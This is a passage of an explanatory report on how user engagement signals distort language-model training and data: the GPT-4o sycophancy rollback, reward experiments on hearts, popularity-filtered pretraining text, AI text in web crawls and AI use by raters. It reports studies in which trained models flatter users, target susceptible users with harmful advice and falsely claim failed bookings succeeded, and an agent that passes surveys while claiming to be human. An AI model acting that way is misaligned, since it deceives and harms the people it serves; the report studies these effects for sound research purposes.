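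### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A more public failure came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with users. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

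OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to "short-term feedback". According to a fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

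Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to trust the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Engagement and considered judgement conflicted almost directly here, though the considered judgement was mostly the company's. Someone who trusts clicks could reply that the update gave users what they liked. OpenAI also made its diagnosis after the fact and called it an early assessment. It published no comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed.

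Two studies from late 2026 make it harder to blame user feedback for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. The models were already highly sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers. Later training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results are for preference training in general, and a reward based on a live audience's reactions could behave differently.

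Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human choices themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote, voters only slightly preferred the more agreeable answer overall. The preference was much stronger when the user had made an unjustified claim about morals or relationships, with the more agreeable answer winning 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries, the difference was −2 points. People's preference for being told they are right therefore seems to depend on who is choosing and what they think the choice is for.

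### Hearts at three different weights

When training gives a bad result, it is usually impossible to tell whether the signal was poor or the training optimized too hard for a decent one. Han and colleagues, at Meta, ran an experiment that helps to separate these causes. They trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's answer would get a heart, which users gave to about one answer in a thousand. Then they trained three versions of a Llama model with identical rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

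| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With more weight on hearts, the chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and kept saying goodbye. Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, answers with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant conversation. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so in answer after answer when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

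The users who gave those hearts liked the conversations, and would probably have said so a week later. The mistake was to treat something that accompanied their satisfaction as its cause, which is one form of Goodhart's law. Training on engagement can therefore mislead a model even when users' clicks accurately reflect what they like.

Other users' reactions conflicted with what the developers wanted. People rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized a chatbot for correctly refusing a dangerous request. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

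### Training on users who reward harmful advice

Averages can also make it hard to see which people are harmed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained the safety-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users discussed a harmful habit with a chatbot therapist and gave positive ratings when it encouraged the habit. Others asked the model to book a ticket and couldn't see that its booking tool had failed.

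Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This strategy collects the most thumbs-up, because treating all users the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other. The targeting persisted even when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

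Ordinary tests would struggle to catch such a model. After training with 2% susceptible users, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original. Safeguards during training had mixed results:

- Mixing in safety data barely reduced the harmful advice, even when that data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.
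- Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' failings into their simulation, which is its obvious weakness. They had no real participants, partly for ethical reasons, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. Their experiment shows that if a small group reliably rewards harmful advice, and the model can tell who belongs to it, the model can learn through training to give that group harmful advice. It can't show how many such people use chatbots, or how consistently they would give a thumbs-up to advice that hurts them.

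Bhattacharjee and colleagues later provided evidence on the second condition by testing 14 models without further training. They placed a one-paragraph description of a fictional user before a message from that user containing a doubtful claim. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. Existing models therefore adjust how often they agree based on who they appear to be talking to. The study used invented people and doesn't establish that user feedback caused this behaviour, but chatbots that remember their users give a model the kind of information that targeting requires.

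### How much comes from the signal

In ideal RLHF, a lighter penalty for drifting from the starting model turns a slight user preference into a strong tendency in the model, but it doesn't create a tendency where users have no preference. Suppose a model is equally likely to give two answers that people would endorse equally on reflection, but one includes a compliment and users prefer it by 1.1 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.02, training makes the flattering answer about 117 times as likely as the plain one. If users were indifferent to the compliment, the two answers would remain equally likely however small the penalty.

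In this ideal case, the direction of the distortion depends on the signal and its size on the strength of optimisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a training experiment, though an AI judge supplied the rewards. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one small Llama model to show more of it and another to show less. The gap between the two models in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. With 20 randomly selected values, the gaps went in both directions.

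In real training, the reward model only estimates how people react. Strong optimisation can find answers that the reward model overrates and few people would like, such as one that says goodbye five times in a row. It can therefore amplify faults in people's reactions and also expose errors in the reward model that weaker optimisation would never have reached.

The hearts experiment suggests how engagement and considered judgement might diverge in practice. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 produced more than half of the total increase in goodbyes, so this behaviour came mainly from the signal and appeared under light optimisation. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 caused three quarters of the loss in helpfulness. Any extra goal would probably have caused some of that loss, because training more for hearts leaves less training for helpfulness. These results come from only three versions of one model,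 and the smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

OpenAI's account fits this division too. Thumbs-up ratings pushed the model towards agreement, which became a serious problem when the signal opposing it lost influence. Giving the ratings less weight, or strengthening the opposing reward, might have been enough to prevent this. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the manipulation in their experiments to imperfect feedback, and preliminary tests with a different training method gave similar results. Developers can make a chatbot less gushing by giving user reactions less weight, but to protect the 2% they would need feedback that shows when a thumbs-up has rewarded something harmful.

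## How engagement-selected text affects pretraining

Developers have also used votes to choose pretraining text, so votes can influence a model well before anyone rewards it for pleasing users. This influence is less direct than that of rewards. A vote helps to select one page among billions, and post-training can suppress much of what the model learned from that page. Votes could still matter if they shift the whole collection in one direction.

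### From Reddit karma to a quality filter

WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2, was filtered only loosely by votes. It included pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a cutoff too low for a small engagement advantage to matter much. Reddit users were also voting on the post, perhaps after reading only its headline, and not necessarily on the linked page. GPT-2 came out in 2019, when people had written almost all of those pages, so WebText could pass on Reddit users' taste in links but not an engagement advantage of AI-generated content.

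The DataComp-LM classifier, usually called the DCLM filter, uses votes indirectly. It is a fastText classifier, a small, fast program that judges a document by its words and short phrases. Its positive examples are upvoted Reddit explanations and the AI-generated answers in OpenHermes 2.5, but nobody votes on the pages it scores.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how such a classifier ranks pages. If it works perfectly, the score of a page $x$ is

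$$s(x) = \frac{p_{+}(x)}{p_{+}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{+}$ is the probability of finding such a page among the positive examples and $p_{\text{web}}$ is the probability of finding it on the web. Suppose that "it's important to note" appears in 4% of the AI-generated examples, 0.4% of the Reddit answers and 0.2% of web pages. If the positive examples are half AI-generated and half from Reddit, the phrase appears in 2.2% of them, which is 11 times its rate on the web. A page with that phrase and nothing else to distinguish it would score 11/12, or 0.92. A phrase typical of popular Reddit explanations, such as "think of it like", would raise a page's score in the same way.

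The age of the web pages also affects what the filter learns. The DCLM pool of crawled text ends before 2023, so if the ordinary pages came from it, hardly any were AI-written. Chatbots' writing habits would then have been common in the positive examples and nearly absent from the rest, a difference that a classifier learns easily. A filter trained against today's web would learn a weaker association between those habits and the positive examples.

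Developers still build on this filter. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second classifier trained partly on synthetic text. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) extended it to other languages and compared it with a filter for educational value. Models trained on text chosen by the two filters performed about equally well. Using upvoted answers therefore seems to improve test scores little more than an educational filter would, though these scores may not reflect differences in style.

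### Does the filter favour AI-like text?

A strict filter seems to work mainly by throwing out bad pages, rather than by collecting pages that resemble its positive examples. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered with several sets of positive examples, one of which combined OpenHermes with the Reddit answers. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on science questions. But for most sets, including that one, the models got better at predicting the positive examples only up to a point, then got worse as filtering became stricter. With OpenOrca, another collection of AI-generated answers, strict filtering left models worse at predicting those answers than no filtering.

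This result weakens the case that the DCLM filter fills training sets with AI-like text, but doesn't refute it. Because the score depends on a ratio, the positive examples that least resemble the web have the most influence, and those could well be the chatbot answers in OpenHermes. Nait Saada and colleagues treated OpenHermes and the Reddit answers as a single set, so their results can't show which of the two influenced the filter more.

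In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested the DCLM filter on a related problem, the leakage of test questions into training data. They mixed 35 questions, with solutions, from three standard benchmarks into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked the whole collection with four quality filters. The DCLM filter placed every question from two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common in the training data. Their own filter, trained on broader judgements of quality such as accuracy and clarity, did not noticeably favour the questions.

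They suggest that the DCLM filter gives high scores to a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning, a format found in both its positive examples and exams. Chatbot answers that people paste onto websites often have this format too, but the experiment measured benchmark leakage, not AI authorship. A direct test would add human and AI pages on the same topics to the documents and compare their ranks. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the filter favors AI or human text, if either, and by how much.

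Some developers might welcome such a preference. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents synthetic text as the latest step in pretraining, a response to the exhaustion of usable web text, and compares ways of having a model rephrase existing pages. AI authorship is therefore not a defect in itself, but AI text that spread because it drew reactions may carry the faults that provoked those reactions.

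### Training on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) directly tested how popular text affects a model. They drew two training sets of about 1.22 million tokens each from a million Twitter posts dated 2021 to 2023. One contained tweets of fewer than 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The other contained tweets of more than 100 tokens with no reactions.

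The researchers continued the pretraining of four models on one set or the other. They then trained all of these models, along with copies that had not been trained on the tweets, on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. The reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, which the models had to work through step by step. The main safety test was AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the risk of each response, and the researchers rescaled the ratings so that 100 is the highest risk.

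| Model | Reasoning: popular short tweets | Reasoning: unpopular long tweets | Reasoning: no tweets | Risk: popular short tweets | Risk: unpopular long tweets | Risk: no tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.2 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 88.8 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 44.4 | 43.2 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.4 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 88.0 | 71.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.4 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 46.4 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

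All four models reasoned worse and gave riskier responses after training on the popular short tweets than after training on the unpopular long ones. On a second safety test, HH-RLHF, Llama's risk score was 70.8 after training on the popular tweets, 63.4 after the unpopular ones and 57.2 without any tweets.

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. The best-known figures are for Llama 3 8B, which Xing and colleagues found to be the most sensitive of the four. Its reasoning score was 14.9 points lower after training on the popular tweets than after training on the unpopular ones, compared with 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B. For Qwen2.5 7B, the difference in risk was only 1.2 points. The paper's claim about "dark traits" also depends heavily on Llama, whose psychopathy score on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after the popular tweets and to 39.7 after the unpopular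 ones. Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed close to 1 after either set.

The control tweets also lowered Llama's reasoning score by 5.1 points and raised its risk score by 6.6, so the difference between the two sets can account for only part of the fall from 77.2 to 57.2.

### Popularity, length and tweets in general

The main comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups of tweets differ in both popularity and length. Xing and colleagues therefore also selected tweets by one property at a time. The revised version of their paper adds random tweets and ordinary web text from C4, a cleaned collection. All the results below are for Llama 3 8B. The long-document test, RULER, requires a model to find and combine details in a long text.

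| Text used for further training | Reasoning | Long documents | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Unpopular tweets, any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Popular tweets, any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Long tweets, any popularity | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
| Short tweets, any popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Popular short tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
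| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Selecting tweets by popularity, regardless of length, lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, while selecting by length alone lowered it by 10. Length had the larger effect on safety. Choosing short tweets over long ones raised the risk score by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 points for choosing popular tweets over unpopular ones.

Random tweets are the best comparison for selection by engagement, since a developer who ignored popularity would get something like them. Compared with random tweets, popular tweets of any length lowered Llama's reasoning score by 12.7 points, but they also lowered its risk score by 11.9 points. So this experiment supports the claim that selecting for popularity harms reasoning, but not that it makes a model less safe. Llama's reasoning score fell more than half as much after training on ordinary web text as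 it did after the popular short tweets, so some of the damage probably came from the extra training itself.

Part of the loss also seems to come from answering without reasoning first. After training on popular short tweets, Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, about three quarters of them with no reasoning. After training on short tweets of any popularity, it got 402 wrong, 30% of them with no reasoning. The gap between the popular short and unpopular long sets was 14.9 points when the test asked for step-by-step reasoning and 4.6 when it didn't. A model that imitates one-line posts may therefore skip reasoning without losing much knowledge. But even with ten times as many instruction examples, Llama remained 17.3 points below its original reasoning score.

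It isn't clear which feature of popular tweets causes the damage. The popular short tweets were angrier and more negative than the control tweets, which fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's engagement ranking promoted anger. They also contained fewer duplicates, so repetition can't explain the damage. Xing and colleagues treat these differences only as possible causes.

The experiment was an extreme test, because tweets were the only text in the additional pretraining. When popular short tweets made up 20% of the mixture and unpopular long ones the rest, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning, almost the same as its 72.1 with no popular tweets. Its risk score barely changed, at 68.6 compared with 68.0. Developers who filter and mix their sources are unlikely to train a model on text made up almost entirely of popular short tweets.

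Another limitation is that people wrote nearly all of the tweets, since most date from before ChatGPT's release or the first months after it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of choosing text by engagement, but not whether AI text that gets high engagement does the same damage.

Wu and colleagues found an advantage for AI in posts of at least 50 words, which would have been too long for the popular short set of tweets, and the AI-heavy posts tended to be longer still. If length has a similar effect in LinkedIn posts, choosing them by engagement could help a model by favouring longer text, though the popularity effect might still harm it.

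### The case for leaving junk in

Bad text may harm large models less than the tweet experiment suggests. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, then measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample for long enough.

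The researchers then deliberately added junk text to the training data. Documents with their words in random order hurt the smallest model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without, except with the largest amount, where its training ended before it caught up. Shuffled text still contains information about which words occur together. Strings of random letters barely harmed larger models.

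The comparison with the DCLM filter is a little unfair, because the full pipeline kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. A long training run for a large model would have had to repeat those tokens thousands of times. Mohri and colleagues repeated the experiment with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, but only for RefinedWeb, a milder filter that keeps 13%. They estimate from those results that training on the whole crawl would start to beat training on RefinedWeb at around $10^{30}$ operations, far more than today's models use, so filters still help for now.

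The two papers used different training setups, which helps reconcile their results. Mohri and colleagues mixed junk with better text from the start, so a large enough model could learn to tell them apart. Xing and colleagues further trained finished models on tweets alone, and even they found almost no harm when 20% of the data was junk.

Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but part of the concern about engagement is that models will imitate the text they are trained on. A model trained on a lot of clickbait should be better at predicting clickbait, which counts as an improvement by their measure. Whether it also writes clickbait depends on its later training. They also acknowledge that false text that looks just like good text could do harm, though they found little of it in Common Crawl. Their crawl ends before 2023, and fluent, unreliable text has since become much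 cheaper to produce.

### How much AI text web crawls contain

In 2024, the FineWeb team, which builds open pretraining data from Common Crawl, counted words and phrases that ChatGPT tends to overuse and found a steep rise in the crawls made after the chatbot's release. Models trained on those crawls did not do noticeably worse than models trained on earlier ones. This is reassuring, but AI text was much rarer in 2024 than it is now.

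*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough current estimate of how many web pages contain AI text. The researchers ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, and used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 32.8% among English-only pages. On .com sites it had risen from 7.0% in early 2024 to 29.5%, so the FineWeb result may not apply to a crawl made today.

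The estimate for English is more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier, although both teams used the same open detector from Pangram. Some of the gap has a simple explanation. If a detector catches a share $s$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, the true share of AI pages is

$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

Visokay and colleagues' tests suggest that $s$ is about 0.72 for fully AI-generated English text, and Bestvater and colleagues put $f$ at about 1%. Correcting for these rates raises the 10% to 12.7%. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of captures. If the other sample had the same proportion of such pages, and the detector flagged none of them, excluding them would raise the share to about 22%. The rest of the gap may come from differences in how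 the teams set the detector's threshold, extracted the text and weighted the pages, so the true figure for English remains quite uncertain.

The marketing firm Graphite estimated that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal. A pretraining set that combines crawls from many years would contain a smaller share of AI text, because older pages contain less of it.

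Engagement doesn't seem to be driving this growth in AI text. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six groups by how many links they receive from other sites and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group and 27.5% in the least-linked group. The two least-linked groups accounted for 79% of the overall increase since 2021. Links are a rough sign of approval, and AI text has spread most on the sites that get the fewest, as it would if its low cost were the main cause. A developer who chose pages by their links, as WebText roughly did, might end up with less AI text than one who chose at random.

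Common Crawl also misses many of the posts whose engagement researchers have measured, because it can't reach pages behind a login and many large social networks block crawlers. A popular LinkedIn post is therefore more likely to reach a training set because another site copied it or because LinkedIn's owner trains on its own data.

### Removing AI text with a detector

Developers could run a detector over a crawl and delete whatever it flags. How well this works depends on the base rate, the share of pages that really contain AI text. The share of deleted pages that are AI-written is

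$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages and 28.5% of old bilingual pages as AI-generated, though they had set it to flag only 1% of human text in a benchmark. They suspect website templates trigger many of these errors. The table applies these error rates to 1,000 pages of each kind, assuming the detector catches 72% of AI pages in both.

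| Out of 1,000 pages | English only | English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with AI text | 328 | 202 |
| AI pages deleted | 236 | 145 |
| Human pages deleted | 30 | 227 |
| Human share of deleted pages | 11% | 61% |
| AI share of remaining pages | 12.5% | 9% |

The filter works fairly well on English-only pages. It deletes few human-written pages and cuts the share containing AI text by more than half, although one in eight of the remaining pages still contains some. On bilingual pages, most of what it deletes is human-written. On English pages from 2020, it would delete 45 out of every 1,000, almost all of them human-written, which is a good reason not to use it on old crawls.

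A better detector would solve much of this problem. Pangram's commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as AI-generated. It caught about 87% of AI texts on one benchmark, an estimate based on its overlap with the open model. At those rates, it would leave about 6% AI text among the English-only pages and delete almost no human ones. But Pangram charges by the word, and a crawl contains more than a billion usable pages. Even Visokay and colleagues could afford to use it only on a small sample.

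The AI pages that detectors miss are the ones that look least like AI, perhaps because somebody edited them or a newer model wrote them. Detectors also flag text that people wrote with a language model's help. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of one set of such essays and scientific texts. Deleting these would remove a good deal of human thought along with the AI phrasing.

Removing AI text also leaves in human posts that became popular for bad reasons. People wrote almost all of the tweets that most damaged Llama's reasoning, and many of those tweets were below the open detector's 50-word minimum.

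## How ratings and preference comparisons are distorted

A preference label records that a person judged one answer better than another. The label is false if an AI made the choice, and misleading if the person picked the longer answer without weighing its content or voted on a site where people were looking for entertainment. Researchers have to observe raters at work to learn whether people are doing the judging. They can test whether length sways raters by comparing answers that differ in length but not in quality. Votes from a website are harder to check because somebody has to judge the same answers again in another setting.

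### Raters who let AI do the work

Concern about AI doing raters' work began with a study of a writing task, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received $1 each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. A classifier trained on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries attributed 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries to AI, depending on the confidence threshold. Keystroke records supported the classifier, which labelled all five summaries typed without pasting as human-written. But the sample was tiny, and the task may have encouraged AI use because summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

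Rating two answers takes less effort than writing, so there is less to gain from cheating. The best direct evidence on how often workers use AI comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the research platform Prolific, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions. About two thirds of them had done so at least once, but 5% of all the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

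Workers also used ChatGPT for tasks other than writing. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other exact answers, and 55% involved something subjective, such as their own attitudes or preferences. The 1% figure could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

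Raters who work for AI companies may behave differently from people filling in surveys, but the evidence about them is anecdotal and doesn't show how often they use AI or misreport their preferences. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that companies dismiss people for using AI "all the time", and another admitted using it and shared what looked like a termination letter. A fourth contractor, who had worked on several companies' models, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

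Researchers who hire crowd workers often notice AI use too. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI-generated responses, and six of those 44 had kept such responses in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

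Other developers use AI raters openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference dataset for which models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled answers using nearly the same guideline as the human annotators. The human guideline evidently covered the use of language models, because the developers had to delete the sentences about it from the AI version. A "human" label in a dataset like this may therefore reflect a model's advice.

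### What AI labels do to a reward model

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, 75% of raters preferred answer A to answer B, which gave a score gap of 1.10. If 10% of the raters had clicked at random, A's share would have fallen to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97. Random clicking weakens a preference but can't reverse it. If the same 10% had instead relayed the choice of an AI that always picks B, A's share would have fallen further, to 67.5%, and the gap to 0.73.

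Raters who relay an AI's vote can also reverse a close result. If 52% of people prefer A and a tenth of the raters relay an AI's vote for B, A's share drops to 46.8% and the reward model learns to score B higher. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues measured, the result would reverse only if fewer than about 50.5% of people preferred A.

If raters for AI companies cheat as rarely as Prolific workers do, AI use should have little effect on the average label. Its concentration among a few workers is more worrying, because on a small team one person could supply much of a company's data on some topic and have a chatbot do most of the work.

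### Telling people from AI agents

A rater might also have an AI do the whole job. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. It takes on an invented identity, remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse as a person would and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When instructed to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was an AI model, it always typed 17.

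Westwood showed that such fraud is possible, but this is little evidence of how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the paper and its follow-ups overstate their case and conflate separate risks, though one coauthor works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Some apparent bots are actually people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes workers abroad with poor English who fill in surveys for the money.

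The most careful check so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, which showed how often each test wrongly flags a human. Five tests worked well. The most effective analyzed typing rhythm, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the service that draws on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not reliably higher than the in-person rate.

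Every agent that worked alone failed the tests unless its designer had seen them. One designer who had seen them built an agent that always passed, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The tests were weaker when a person worked alongside the agent, and a third of those attempts with OpenAI's Atlas browser passed. This matters for preference data because a contractor who consults a chatbot still types like a person.

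Companies can also discourage AI use. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment on summaries, with 720 Prolific workers. Some workers were asked directly not to use AI and were shown the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. The image would be less of an obstacle now that chatbots can read screenshots. Asking workers directly not to use AI also had a drawback, since even the summaries that looked human kept fewer of the abstracts' key terms.

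Workers have a financial incentive to use AI. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 in studies whose instructions visibly banned AI. Excluding the workers who use AI most often would help more than checking each response. Without the top 5%, the share of AI-assisted submissions would have been 0.4% instead of 1%, although a platform would have to identify those workers first.

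None of these methods easily catches a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the raters' choices. An AI model labels the same items, and the researchers measure how much raters agree with one another beyond what the AI's labels would predict. Suppose the AI picks answer B in fifty comparisons, and B has an obvious flaw in ten of them. Careful raters will tend to reject B in the same ten, while raters who copied the AI will show no such extra agreement. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but it works best if the researchers can guess what the raters' chatbot would have chosen.

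### A bonus for length

Raters can agree with one another because they share a bias. Suppose a short answer has a quality of 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a worse answer, 200 words longer, has a quality of 0.6. Raters who judge quality alone will usually choose the short one. If they unconsciously add 0.3 for every extra 100 words, the longer answer scores 1.2, and they will usually choose it instead.

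| | Score of short answer | Score of long answer | Chance that the short answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Quality plus length bonus | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |

The bonus reverses the choice when the worse answer is more than 133 words longer, and training amplifies the mistake. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.1, ideal RLHF on quality alone makes the short answer about 55 times as likely as the long one. With the bonus, the long answer becomes about seven times as likely as the short one.

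The size of the bonus here is invented, but developers do run into the problem. Meta had to add a length penalty when it trained its advert-writing model on clicks. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that length also biases AI models used as judges. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that pairwise comparisons also tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers.

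Shared working conditions could make such biases worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions of paid annotation may change what raters notice and reward, and may do so for many raters at once. For example, tired raters might skim and so give more weight to a tidy layout. The paper proposes a way to audit for this effect but does not show that it happens. If it does, hiring more raters would help less, because their errors would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 raters provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones.

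### Familiar text and flattering text

Raters also favour text that feels familiar, a tendency that *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls typicality bias. The paper attributes this bias to well-established findings in cognitive psychology, and it fits the earlier suggestion that people mistake ease of reading for quality. The probability that a pretrained model assigns to an answer approximates how familiar it feels. According to The Decoder, the researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset and found that people preferred the more probable ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that the preference remains when both answers are equally correct, so accuracy doesn't explain it.

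Training can compound this bias in an unusual way. Suppose raters' scores include a bonus of α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the starting model, $p$. Ideal RLHF multiplies $p$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, so for answers of equal quality the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p \times e^{\alpha \log p / \beta} = p^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

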